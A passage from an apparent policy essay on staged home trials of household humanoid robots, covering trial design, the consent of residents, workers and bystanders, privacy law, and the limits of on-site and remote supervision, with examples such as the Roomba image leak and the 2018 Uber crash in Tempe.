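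The conditions for going back to an earlier stage should depend on a failure's consequences as well as its frequency. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) argue that people may tolerate a fairly frequent failure if its effects are contained and easy to repair, but that a low probability does not excuse an irreversible harm. On that view, a robot that chips a plate every week could stay in stage 2, but a robot that pulled a full pan off a shelf above a resident would have to go back after one incident, even if the pan missed her.

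*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends using the same small set of core measures from simulation through to field studies. In the home trial these could be injuries, near misses and interventions, each per 100 robot-hours. An engineer in the room can grab a tilting glass that a remote operator may not notice, so if interventions drop after the engineer leaves, the reason may be that nobody saw the mistakes.

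### From a fenced area to everyone on site

In a workplace trial, the employer can control who comes near the robot by deciding who works each shift and who has a key. A trial of a robot in a hotel laundry might have the following stages.

| Step (illustration) | People near the robot | Tasks and supervision | Conditions for moving up | Events that send it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced area | Nobody while it moves | Folds towels; a technician watches from outside | It stops every time someone opens the gate, and drops nothing that could hurt a person | It reaches over the fence or fails to stop: back to the laboratory |
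| Trained staff | Six volunteers who have practised stopping it | Also hands towels to workers; a supervisor is in the room | No injury; every near miss has a known cause | Any injury, or a worker has to jump out of its way: back behind the fence |
| Everyone on site | All staff, cleaners and contractors, but no guests | Also pushes trolleys along staff corridors; a supervisor is in the building | Yearly review | An injury, or repeated near misses with untrained people: back to trained staff |

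Agility's warehouse robots are still at the first of these steps.

Van Lier and colleagues propose that robots that keep learning after delivery should enter workplaces before homes. In the first of their four stages, developers make the robot's behaviour predictable enough for people to anticipate. Experts then decide which settings suit the robot, and send it back for more work if none does. Next, an organisation such as a museum or hospital introduces it gradually and finds out which learned behaviours everyone there can accept. In the last stage, the robot enters private homes, where those behaviours set the boundaries for what it may learn. Van Lier and colleagues prefer to start with organisations because the people affected are easy to identify and several people can oversee the robot.

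This order suits some of the questions a trial must answer. A hotel trial can test whether remote operators react in time and whether staff report near misses, and the results should carry over to homes reasonably well. But a year in a laundry will not show how the robot responds to a cat on the worktop. The order also puts the earliest risk on employees, who may find it hard to refuse, and van Lier and colleagues themselves warn that even a small risk can be unfair if workers bear all of it. A workplace trial therefore provides good evidence for stage 1 at home but cannot replace that stage.

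### Who should go first

A company can most easily find its first trial homes among its own staff, as 1X has done and GigaAI reportedly planned to do. Employees recognise a malfunction quickly and can describe it precisely. But a trial in their homes may make the robot look more capable than it is, especially if the company has already used those homes for training. ChoZan's *NEO Home Robot* reports that 1X trained its Redwood model on data from offices and employees' homes. Testing the robot in those same homes would reveal little about how well it works in unfamiliar ones.

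With paid volunteers, the company can choose homes that differ from one another. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández suggest recruiting from each social group in set proportions, and paying enough to be fair but not so much that people feel unable to refuse. They also suggest keeping some homes out of training and using them only for testing.

Stage 1 should not enrol people who might be unable to push the robot's arm away, because the benefit to them is too small to justify asking them to take the greatest risk. The robot works for only two hours a day, with an engineer in the room who could do tasks such as picking up a dropped phone. Phase I cancer trials traditionally enrol patients for whom other treatments have failed, partly because those patients have the most to hope for. A disabled adult who cannot pick up a phone would likewise gain more from a robot than an engineer would, but not under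 the conditions of stage 1.

Leaving disabled people out for too long also weakens a trial. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) found that researchers often test care robots on stand-ins, such as non-disabled adults for a feeding robot, and that some dementia studies exclude people with dementia. Such studies provide little evidence about the intended users. eWeek's *1X's $20K Robot Targets US Homes in 2026* describes help for elderly and disabled people as an eventual goal for NEO, after the early adopters. In the illustrative trial, disabled adults could help choose the tasks before stage 1 and receive robots in stage 3, when the robot works for long enough to be useful. The trial would still exclude frail residents.

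Early homes can also differ from later ones in ways nobody thought to check. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists in a large study of existing images. But in Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections made it reject images or time out.

Suppose one home in ten has a glass door that the robot's cameras cannot detect. If the company picks homes at random, there is a 59% chance that none of the first five has such a door, and a 12% chance that none of the 20 stage 2 homes does. With 100 homes, the chance is practically zero. But if all 100 belong to technology workers in new flats, they may well have the same kind of doors. The company should therefore list features that could cause trouble, such as glass doors, thick rugs and weak Wi-Fi, and recruit homes that have them.

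### Comparison groups

If the robot traps someone's hand, the video and force readings show the cause, so researchers don't need a comparison group. Falls are harder to explain because roughly one in four Americans over 65 falls each year anyway. Among 100 of them, about two would fall in any 30-day stage without a robot. If three fell while living with one, the total wouldn't show whether the robot had made their homes more dangerous or had even prevented some falls by picking things up off the floor.

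Households could record falls, burns and breakages for 30 days before the robot arrives, then compare them with a month with the robot. This costs little, but the month with the robot might include Christmas, and people who expect a robot may tidy up first. A better method is to recruit 200 homes for stage 3 and randomly choose 100 to get the robot now, while the others keep the same records and get theirs later. In a stepped-wedge design, groups start one after another in random order, so everyone gets the technology and those still waiting serve as the comparison. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* includes this design among its options.

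Two groups of 100 homes would be enough to answer some questions. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández calculate that a trial needs 64 homes per group to detect a medium-sized difference in an average score, and 167 per group to detect a rise in task success from 50% to 65%. Serious injuries are far too rare for groups of either size to show a difference. The company can use the comparison group for common events such as stumbles and breakages, and investigate every serious injury individually.

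Companies can also compare two versions of the software. Salvador reports that the American company Figure tested humanoids on tidying, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes (*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). The robots completed 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. This is strong evidence that the data helped, but it does not show whether a home is safer with or without the robot. Qiu and colleagues note that many studies of care robots do not compare the robot with a simpler system or a human helper, so a benefit might come from the AI model, the robot's body, its novelty, or the staff who came with it.

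### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Several researchers have proposed testing AI in phases, as drugs are tested. *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* (London and Danks, 2018) suggests that driverless cars go through early tests in simulation and controlled spaces, then closely monitored use that moves from easy to hard conditions, and finally confirmatory tests in ordinary conditions. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) sets out phases for AI in healthcare. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) places a limited pilot before a controlled trial and continues to assess the product after release.

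The most serious objection is that a robot's software, unlike a drug, changes during the trial. London and Danks reply that regulators should assess the hardware, the software and the conditions of use as one package, and reassess it whenever any part changes. A company that updates its software every week would never finish this assessment. The device makers' sequence is more practical, because it allows changes during early studies and settles the design before the pivotal one. In the home trial, the company could revise the software between steps in stages 1 and 2, then hold it fixed for the 30 days of stage 3.

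30-day stages are reasonable because injuries from collisions are usually visible at once. Some may object that a robot trial could therefore move faster than a drug trial, where liver damage may take months to appear, but some robot harms are also delayed. A blanket left on a heater may not catch fire right away, and residents who watch the robot closely in week one may be stepping over its arm by week four. Other harms, such as an older resident losing strength because she no longer carries anything, would take longer than the whole trial and could be detected only through the register of buyers.

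There is also no placebo, since people can tell whether they have a robot. Surgeons run comparative trials despite the same problem. Although residents will know their group, the experts who judge the videos need not know which software version they are watching.

Cancer researchers assume that a higher dose is at least as toxic as a lower one, so a bad result at 20 milligrams also rules out 33 milligrams. In a robot trial, a more cautious setting can be riskier. A slower robot blocks a narrow kitchen for longer, and an engineer in the room is another person someone could trip over. The company therefore cannot work out the risk of one setting from results at another and has to observe each new combination directly. This weakens the case for the statistical models that Jaki and colleagues prefer, at least until robot trials have produced enough data to fit them.

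These objections don't rule out starting with small groups, writing the conditions in advance, settling the design before the largest stage or following up after sale. Clinical trials are a less useful guide to dealing with people who never agreed to take part. London and Danks concede that tests on public roads expose other drivers to risk without their consent, and propose a regulator with the power to change or halt the test. Each new stage of a home trial also exposes more visitors and neighbours, and the 100 homes of stage 3 could easily expose several hundred.

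## Consent from households, workers and bystanders

A resident who joins the illustrative trial agrees to let a 60-kilogram robot work beside her and its cameras film her home. From stage 2, she also agrees to let a remote operator watch her through those cameras. If the company asks for one signature to cover all three, it won't learn which, if any, she would have refused.

Cleaning services launched or reported in 2026 show that consent to recording, to the physical risk of a robot and to being watched by a remote operator can be separate. The OECD incident database entry *Startup Offers Free Home Cleaning in Exchange for AI Training Data* (2026) reports that Shift, a New York start-up, cleans homes for free and films the work with head-mounted cameras to train household robots. Its customers accept recording without having a robot in the house. In San Francisco, the start-up Gatsby sends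 a robot that works with no live operator, so its customers accept the physical risk without a stranger watching. A rival, Tau Robotics, asks customers to accept all three. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* reports that a Tau employee steers each robot from the company's premises and watches the live feed throughout the visit.

Physical contact with a robot, recording and remote operation can cause different harms, so a person can reasonably accept one and refuse another. A person knows about a bruise, and it heals. A recording can resurface years later, and a remote operator can learn that a resident lives alone even if nobody saves the video. Consent to recording can also depend on its purpose. A resident may be happy for engineers to review footage to find out why a glass fell, but not for the company to train its next robot control policy on video of her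 kitchen.

Chiang and colleagues (2024) collect six qualities of good consent from earlier work on data collection: freely given, revertible, informed, enthusiastic, specific and unburdensome. Asking about each risk or use separately makes consent more specific but more burdensome. Four yes-or-no questions, covering physical risk, recording for safety, recording for training and remote viewing, still fit on one page.

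### The Roomba test images

In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled pictures from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner so that its software could learn to recognise objects. They shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. After the leak became public in December 2022, nearly a dozen testers described their experience for MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023).

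iRobot's defence was that the people in the pictures were employees and paid data collectors who had signed consent agreements. The testers' copies did let iRobot use images for "machine learning and object detection", but never mentioned that other people would look at them. One tester had assumed that the company would check the video only if something went wrong. Several Americans did not know that their pictures would leave the country. iRobot said that tests involving labelling had their own specific terms, but it would not share the agreements.

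According to iRobot, the agreement also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot worked. Albert Fox Cahn, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, objected that this left one person to affirm the consent of everyone in the home. The testers had agreed to be recorded, but many had not knowingly agreed to let people view the recordings, and the other people in their homes may not have agreed to either.

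### What newer programmes promise

Tau is much more open about its data practices. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) explains that cameras on the robot's head and wrists film the whole visit, and that Tau trains its AI on the footage without blurring faces. The microphones stay off, and the robot keeps out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer allows it in. Tau promises not to use facial recognition or sell the data. But it keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks for deletion, and its licence to use the footage continues after the customer's account ends. Tau calls recording "how the service works", so anyone who objects to it cannot use the service. A customer can read these terms before booking, but a flatmate who comes home during the visit can be filmed without having agreed to them.

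1X offers buyers of NEO more control. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes an app that lets owners choose when operators may take over and which rooms the robot may not enter under remote control. 1X also promises to blur the face of anyone who does not want to appear. Owners can opt out of helping to improve the robot, according to the company's answers in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*. Early buyers would have lost more by refusing remote viewing, since a person steered NEO in every task it performed for a Wall Street Journal reporter, as Fortune (2025) noted. 1X's *Privacy Policy*, dated 27 October 2025, covers website visitors, orders and job applicants, but does not mention footage from the robot's cameras.

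### When the law requires consent

The main American regulation on research with people, the Common Rule, requires an ethics committee's approval and, in most cases, informed consent. It also forbids consent forms that make participants give up legal rights. It applies only to research that a federal agency funds or conducts, and to institutions that have promised to follow it, so it normally does not cover a company that tests a household robot with its own money. But medical devices have similar rules of their own, and some states, such as Maryland, extend the federal rules to privately funded research. In those states, a company might still argue that it is testing a product and not doing research, which the Common Rule defines as a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge. That argument would be hard to defend for a trial with a written plan and published results.

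Article 61 of the EU's AI Act sets the consent rules for the real-world tests that Article 60 covers. Before consenting, participants must receive clear information about the test's aims, length and possible inconvenience, and about their right to leave without giving a reason. The company must date and document their consent and give them a copy. Under Article 60, anyone who leaves can also demand immediate deletion of their personal data. These rights belong to people who "participate", which arguably excludes a guest who walks past the robot. The rights also do not yet clearly extend to household robots, so they would probably apply there only if a company adopted them voluntarily.

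The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts people who handle personal data for purely personal or household purposes, so a resident may look through the robot's footage for her lost keys. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, and a robot that films a shared landing might raise the same problem. The exemption never covers a company that uses the footage for its own purposes. The company needs a legal basis for filming each identifiable person, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs that person's interests, and it must tell people what it collects.

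Manufacturers often try to make owners responsible for visitors' consent. Help Net Security's *Connected homes* describes a study of smart-home privacy policies in which several companies treated the owner as responsible for the data and told owners to warn visitors or get their consent. This position is weak for a company that trains on the footage, because the GDPR makes whoever decides why and how to use the data responsible for it.

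The United States has no equivalent general law, but some states restrict particular kinds of recording. California, for instance, makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation unless everyone in it agrees.

### Footage that has already trained a model

A company can delete a video and leave it out of future training, but it cannot reliably remove the video's influence from a finished model without retraining it, as Tau admits. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent stops further use of a person's data but does not make the earlier use unlawful.

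Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete models derived from customers' videos that it had reviewed unlawfully. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, said in 2024 that these authorities could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed data. Neither remedy helps someone who agreed and then changed her mind. A trial can help her by keeping footage out of training for a fixed time, say until 30 days after the stage ends, so that if she withdraws before then, no model is trained on her footage.

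### Who can agree to what

| Person (illustration) | Who can agree | What they can withdraw | Training on their footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | She can, for herself only | Any of the four agreements, or the robot itself, at no cost | Only with her agreement, after the 30-day wait |
| Other adults in the home | Each of them, in a private conversation | The same; one refusal of the physical risk keeps the robot out | Only if every adult in the picture has agreed |
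| Children | A parent, but the child can still say no | Parent or child can end the robot's session | Never |
| People with dementia | The person, if she understands the decision; otherwise her legal representative | The robot leaves at any sign of distress | Never |
| Visitors | The visitor; for a child, the child's own parent | The robot parks for the rest of the visit | Never |
| Carers and cleaners | The worker, without the client present | The robot parks during the shift, with no loss of pay | Never |
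| Employees | The worker, after consultation with staff | A move to other duties, with no loss of pay | Only with written agreement; never to judge performance |
| Contractors and customers | Each person; no employer or hotel can agree for them | The robot keeps away from their route | Never |

Engineers could still keep a short recording of an injury or near miss, whoever appears in it, and the company would have to tell people this in advance.

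The company should talk to the other adults in the household without the account holder present, because they may be afraid of the account holder. A partner who controls the app could also use the robot to watch them.

Capacity to consent depends on the decision and can vary from day to day, so a person with dementia may be able to refuse a robot's help but not to weigh up a data licence. Experts in focus groups for *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) doubted whether nursing-home patients can truly give informed consent to data collection, because they may understand so little of it. In England, researchers who include an adult without capacity must consult someone who knows the adult's wishes, and must generally stop if the adult appears to object. The illustrative trial excludes frail residents, but a grandmother with dementia may still come to lunch, and the robot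 should stay parked while she is there.

Carers and cleaners are in the weakest position of anyone in the home. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes, cites earlier findings that domestic workers often face surveillance devices without having a say in their use. A cleaner who objects to the robot may fear losing the client. The company should therefore ask her directly for consent, and the client should agree beforehand to pay her whether or not the robot runs.

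Employees have similar reasons to agree when they would rather refuse, so European data protection authorities regard workers' consent as rarely free. Employers there usually need another legal basis for filming staff. EU law also requires them to consult workers or their representatives about the safety consequences of new technology. German employers with a works council need its agreement before introducing equipment that can monitor staff. American employers may have to bargain with a union, but most private-sector workers do not have one. In the hotel laundry trial, someone other than the manager should recruit the six volunteers, and the manager should not learn who refused.

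Consultation gives workers power they lack individually, since a works council can demand a slower robot or a ban on using the robot's video in disciplinary cases. But it does not replace each worker's own choice about whether to work within the robot's reach.

### Could an ethics committee waive a guest's consent?

In cluster trials, medical researchers test a measure on whole groups, such as villages or hospital wards. If they treat a village's water supply, they cannot exempt a villager who objects. The Ottawa Statement of 2012, an international guideline for such trials, addresses this through waivers of individual consent and through gatekeepers, who can give permission on behalf of the group.

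A gatekeeper is someone with legitimate authority over a group, such as a hospital director. They may allow the trial but may not consent on behalf of individual members. The account holder in a home trial is in much the same position. She can let the robot into her kitchen, but she can't agree to recording on behalf of a visiting friend.

Under the Ottawa Statement, an ethics committee may waive consent if the study would not be feasible otherwise and poses no more than minimal risk. The Common Rule has similar conditions and also requires that the waiver not harm people's rights or welfare. It defines minimal risk as risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations.

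The case for a waiver fails first because asking visitors for consent is feasible. Suppose each of the 100 homes in stage 3 has four different visitors during the 30 days, and explaining the robot takes two minutes. Asking all 400 visitors would take about 13 hours, in a stage with 12,000 robot-hours. Because the illustrative robot stops and waits when a visitor comes in, the company would have little basis for objecting that guests who have heard the explanation will stand further back and make the robot look safer than it is. That objection would matter in a trial of how robots move around guests.

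Whether the minimal-risk condition is met depends on what the guest is exposed to. A parked robot with folded arms is probably about as dangerous as a heavy piece of furniture. The trial is meant to measure the risk from a moving robot, so nobody can promise in advance that it is minimal. Remote viewing also goes beyond what guests encounter in daily life. They do not expect a stranger in an office to watch them drink coffee in a friend's kitchen, even though many people now walk past doorbell cameras.

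A waiver of consent is easier to defend for the neighbour downstairs, whose main risk is fire or flooding, because the company cannot list everyone who might be in the building. She might not even count as a research participant under the Ottawa Statement, since the company collects no data about her and does not direct the robot at her.

Researchers who study robots in public places often don't ask passers-by for consent. In *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025), researchers watched robots on the street for 15.5 hours and saw 29 passers-by help them. They asked for verbal consent before interviews, but did not ask people who only appeared in the recordings. That may be acceptable on a pavement, but the Common Rule treats behaviour as private when people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording it, as they can in most kitchens.

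### What bystanders want

Studies of smart homes and robots suggest that bystanders want a say in what happens, and that information alone does not satisfy them. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* notes that bystanders often don't know a device is present or what it does. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 761 people in the United States about hypothetical situations, from both the owner's and the bystander's perspective. Their premise is that bystanders' preferences vary and can differ from the main users', which is a reason not to let the host guess what bystanders want.

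*Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching* (2025) compared three ways of handling personal data in videos of a robot coach. Letting users approve or reject each sensitive disclosure made the robot's conduct seem much more appropriate, but telling them about data collection without giving them that control made little difference. Participants watched an avatar and no real data was at stake, so people might react more or less strongly in their homes. If the result holds there, a button that stops the camera will make the robot's conduct seem much more appropriate to visitors than a notice on the door will.

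*Designing Privacy-Preserving Visual Perception for Robot Navigation Based on User Privacy Preferences* (2026) found that people tended to prefer lower camera resolution as the robot came closer to something private. But a robot needs its sharpest picture at close range, when it is about to pick something up.

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, surveyed 200 American adults about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals. Far more were glad that such services existed for other people than wanted them for themselves. So a guest who says she approves of home robots may not want one near her.

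A robot can also reveal a resident's private information to guests. *For You, Not for Everyone* (2026) distinguishes what a robot learns about bystanders from what bystanders learn about its user. A robot that reminds a resident about her medicine in front of her friends reveals that she takes it, even if the robot's cameras are off.

None of these studies placed a general-purpose robot in people's homes and then questioned the guests. A trial could survey guests cheaply by sending every willing visitor a short questionnaire that the host never sees.

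### Door notices, guest mode and other measures

| Measure | What it achieves | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Door notice | Tells visitors before they come in | Small children, people who can't read it, and guests who would feel rude leaving |
| Recording light | Shows whether the camera is recording now | Blind visitors; people behind the robot |
| Guest mode | Parks the robot and stops recording without the guest having to ask | Guests whom the robot or host fails to notice |
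| Closed rooms | Keep cameras out of bedrooms and bathrooms | Open doors; private moments in other rooms |
| Automatic blurring | Reduces the harm if footage leaks | Missed frames; bodies, voices and belongings |
| Right to halt the robot | Lets anyone end the physical risk and the filming | People who notice the danger too late, or don't dare |

A notice and a light inform people, but only the last four measures change what the robot does or what the company keeps. Separate lights for recording and remote viewing would be better than a single light, because a remote operator can watch without recording. *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), a study of people with visual impairments around service robots, calls for accessible ways to tell them about a robot's sensors. In a home, this could be a spoken announcement.

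Many robots already let users keep them out of certain rooms. Amazon lets owners of its wheeled home robot, Astro, mark out-of-bounds zones on a map. But the owner controls the map, so it doesn't protect a carer who helps someone dress in the living room.

Blurring faces gives only partial protection. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 6,000 during a ten-minute conversation. If the software finds the guest's face in 99% of them, anyone could still recognise her in the other 60. Even perfect blurring would not have made the picture of the woman on the toilet harmless. Blurring only the people who object also requires the robot to recognise them, probably by storing a template of their faces, so it is better to blur everyone by default. Pablo-Martí and Mir Fernández propose blurring on the robot itself, before the video leaves the home, and using artificial faces to measure how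 often the blurring fails.

Guest mode protects visitors best because it does not depend on their speaking up. In the illustrative trial, the robot would put down its load, use its cameras to drive to its dock, then turn them to the wall and stay there until the host restarted it with the guest's agreement. A weaker version would let the robot carry on but not approach anyone. *Initiation Safety* (Meng and Cruz, 2026) argues that a robot does not have a person's consent to approach or address her just because it can see her. Meng and Cruz programmed an existing humanoid, PAL Robotics' ARI, to turn first its head and then its body towards someone, and to speak only if that person keeps paying attention. In a replay of one recorded encounter, the robot would have waited about 10 seconds before speaking, compared with 3 for a simpler system. They have not yet tested their system in a user study,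 and it does not yet govern reaching or approaching.

Anyone in the home should also be able to halt the robot, by voice or with a large button. Tau allows anyone present to stop a visit, but The Gadgeteer points out that the customer loses the $30 paid for the visit unless Tau chooses to refund it. The risk of losing even a small amount gives the host a reason to talk a nervous guest out of stopping the robot.

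### If bystander consent is impossible

Some of the people a trial endangers will never be able to consent. The pedestrian whom an Uber test car killed in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had not agreed to the risk, and neither has a toddler or a downstairs neighbour in a robot trial. Even an adult guest hears about the robot only when she arrives, when it is awkward to refuse. One response is to stop treating her agreement as consent, since it protects the company more than it protects her. The trial would instead set a stricter limit on the risk to bystanders than on the risk to participants, who chose it and get some benefit from the robot. A monitoring board might set the bystander limit at a tenth of the participants' limit.

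This is a good rule for physical risk, but the trial could not show from its own injury counts that it had met the limit. If visitors were present 5% of the time, the three stages together would produce only about 735 robot-hours around them. The company would have to rely on engineering evidence, mainly that a parked robot with its brakes on cannot hit anyone.

A risk limit also doesn't account for what only the guest knows. If she takes blood thinners or is recovering from a hip operation, a nudge well within the limit could put her in hospital, and she has no occasion to mention this unless someone asks. In most places today, the company would also choose the limit, unless the board included people with no stake in the trial who could speak for visitors and neighbours.

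The strongest reason to keep asking for consent is that a guest is wronged when a stranger secretly watches her, even if nothing leaks and nobody touches her. Lowering the accident rate does not change that. The stricter limit should therefore protect everyone from physical harm, whether or not they have consented. For recording and remote viewing, the company should ask each person who can answer, and switch the cameras off for anyone who refuses or cannot be asked.

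## Supervising the robot on site and from a distance

A resident who lets a remote operator watch her kitchen gives up some privacy and expects safety in return. How much safety she gets depends on how quickly the operator can stop the robot and whether the operator is still paying attention after three uneventful weeks.

The illustrative trial begins with an engineer in the room, moves to one remote operator per robot, and then has each operator supervise five robots. After the robots are sold, the only supervisor might be someone on call. The times below are rough estimates.

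| Level | What the supervisor sees | Time to stop the robot | What the supervisor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the room | The whole room, with its sounds and smells | About 1 second, holding a stop button | Whatever the robot's body hides |
| One remote operator per robot | The robot's camera pictures, and sound if the microphones are on | About 1.3 seconds | Heat, smells, how hard the gripper presses, anything out of shot |
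| One operator for several robots | One home properly; the others as small pictures or alarms | 1.3 seconds in the home on screen, perhaps 10 in another | Quick mistakes in the other homes |
| On-call help | Nothing until the robot or a resident calls | Minutes | Every mistake that nobody reports |

Companies want to share operators between robots because operators' time is expensive. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that each of Tau's cleaning robots needs its own operator and that the company usually sends two robots to a home. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review test, gives the price of a weekly visit with two robots as $60. In the illustrative trial, sharing lets the company supervise the 12,000 robot-hours of stage 3 with 2,400 operator-hours, the same number as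 in stage 2.

### How far the arm moves before anyone can stop it

Suppose an arm is moving towards a resident at 0.5 metres a second. The picture takes 0.15 seconds to reach the operator, who needs about a second to recognise the danger and press the button. The stop command then takes another 0.15 seconds to travel back.

0.5 × (0.3 + 1) = 0.65 metres

The arm moves 65 centimetres before it starts to brake. A perfect connection would shorten that by only 15 centimetres, because most of the delay comes from the operator. At 0.16 metres a second, the stage 1 limit for arms near people, the arm would still move 21 centimetres, which is too far if someone's hand is 10 centimetres away. 1X's product page lists a top hand speed of 8 metres a second for NEO. At a tenth of that speed, the robot's hand would move a metre before the operator's command arrived.

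Supervisors cannot react in time to prevent fast accidents. A gripper can close on a finger in a fraction of a second, and a glass knocked off a 75-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. WHYY's *The rise of personal robots* mentions a Unitree G1 humanoid that kicked a child in the stomach during a martial-arts routine. A person with a stop button probably could not have prevented the injury once the leg was moving.

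Supervisors cannot prevent harm they don't see or recognise, such as a burn from a hot cup that looks cold. They are most useful against slow, visible mistakes, such as a blanket left on a heater. Engineers should set the robot's speed and force limits as if nobody were watching.

### Who steers NEO

1X's product page describes NEO as autonomous by default. For a chore the robot doesn't know, the owner schedules a time for a "1X Expert" to guide it remotely while it learns. Owners can also steer NEO themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

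Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, has given differing accounts of how much work operators will do. According to The Jerusalem Post, he admitted that they would do most of it at first. But Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* quotes him as saying that NEO would do most things in the home autonomously when it shipped, with varying quality. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (July 2026), Mielnik still expected operators to take over the harder tasks.

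The owner sets the hours, closed rooms and blurring, and also decides which tasks the operator performs. According to the Russian technology magazine Computerra, an operator can connect only with the owner's permission, and a ring of light on the robot's head shows when a session is live.

The operator wears a headset and sees through the robot's cameras, but probably can't feel what the robot touches. Road to VR's reviewer compares the job to pouring wine with numb hands. 1X rules out handling hot, sharp and very heavy objects, a sensible limit with or without an operator. In a Wall Street Journal test quoted in Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025), NEO nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt, even with a person in control.

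These sessions are for getting chores done. 1X's product page does not mention anyone watching for danger while NEO works by itself, and an operator who needs permission to connect could not step in during an emergency. To avoid this gap, the illustrative trial allows the robot to move only while a supervisor is on duty.

Sacra's *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, a piece of investor research, predicts that operators will shift from doing the work to catching rare failures. This would save a great deal of labour, but people are bad at catching rare failures.

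### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself around Tempe, Arizona, with one operator in the driver's seat, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash.

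The car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. But Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency if braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to take over. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

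An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react, enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator had spent nearly a third of the 19-minute trip looking down, including 26.5 seconds without a break on an earlier pass along the same stretch of road.

Uber had also removed other safeguards. Five months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic braking to avoid possible radar interference. That system might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations.

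The investigators named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The website Visual Expert calls this ranking surprising, because the investigators accepted that people are bad at monitoring automation. The objection is persuasive because, although the operator chose to watch a show, Uber gave her a job in which lapses were predictable and then didn't check for them. When Uber resumed testing, it went back to two operators in each car and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

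### Attention fades as the robot improves

The NTSB cites studies of air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring in which people became complacent about automation. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so supervisors tend to pay less attention as a robot becomes more reliable.

A 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. People searched cluttered pictures, similar to luggage scans, for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Suppose a home robot improves from one dangerous movement every 10 hours to one every 100, and its operator's miss rate rises from 7% to 30%. The robot would make a tenth as many dangerous movements, but the operator would still miss about two-fifths as many as before.

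Attention can fade within a single trial stage. In a 2020 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, drivers who used a Volvo with automated steering and speed control were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. A driver risks more from inattention than an operator in an office does, so remote operators' attention could fade more, although an office also makes it easier to limit shifts and track where operators look.

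### What supervision hides in the results

The injury count leaves out injuries that operators prevent, so it can rise when supervision weakens even if the robot hasn't changed. Suppose that in stage 2 the robot makes 10 movements that would each injure someone if not stopped, and the operators stop nine. The trial records one injury in 2,400 robot-hours. In stage 3 the robot makes such movements at the same rate, 50 in 12,000 hours, but the operators now watch five robots each and stop only half of the movements. The trial then records 25 injuries, or one every 480 hours, which is five times the stage 2 rate.

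The company can replay each intervention in simulation, or with a dummy in a mock apartment, to estimate the injuries that would have happened without it. In 2020, Waymo published such an analysis of its driving in Arizona. Over about 6 million miles, it counted 18 actual collisions and minor contacts, and another 29 that would probably have happened if the test drivers had not taken over. The replays depend on assumptions about how everyone would have moved, but leaving out those 29 events would amount to assuming that none of them would have happened.

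Supervision can also make the robot look more capable than it is. If the robot picks up a shirt and an operator folds it, careless record-keepers will credit the robot with the whole task. Public demonstrations have the same problem. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten popular videos from robot makers and found that five did not state whether the robot was acting autonomously.

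### Help, correction and rescue

An intervention log should separate three kinds of intervention.

| Type | Definition | Example (illustration) | What it measures |
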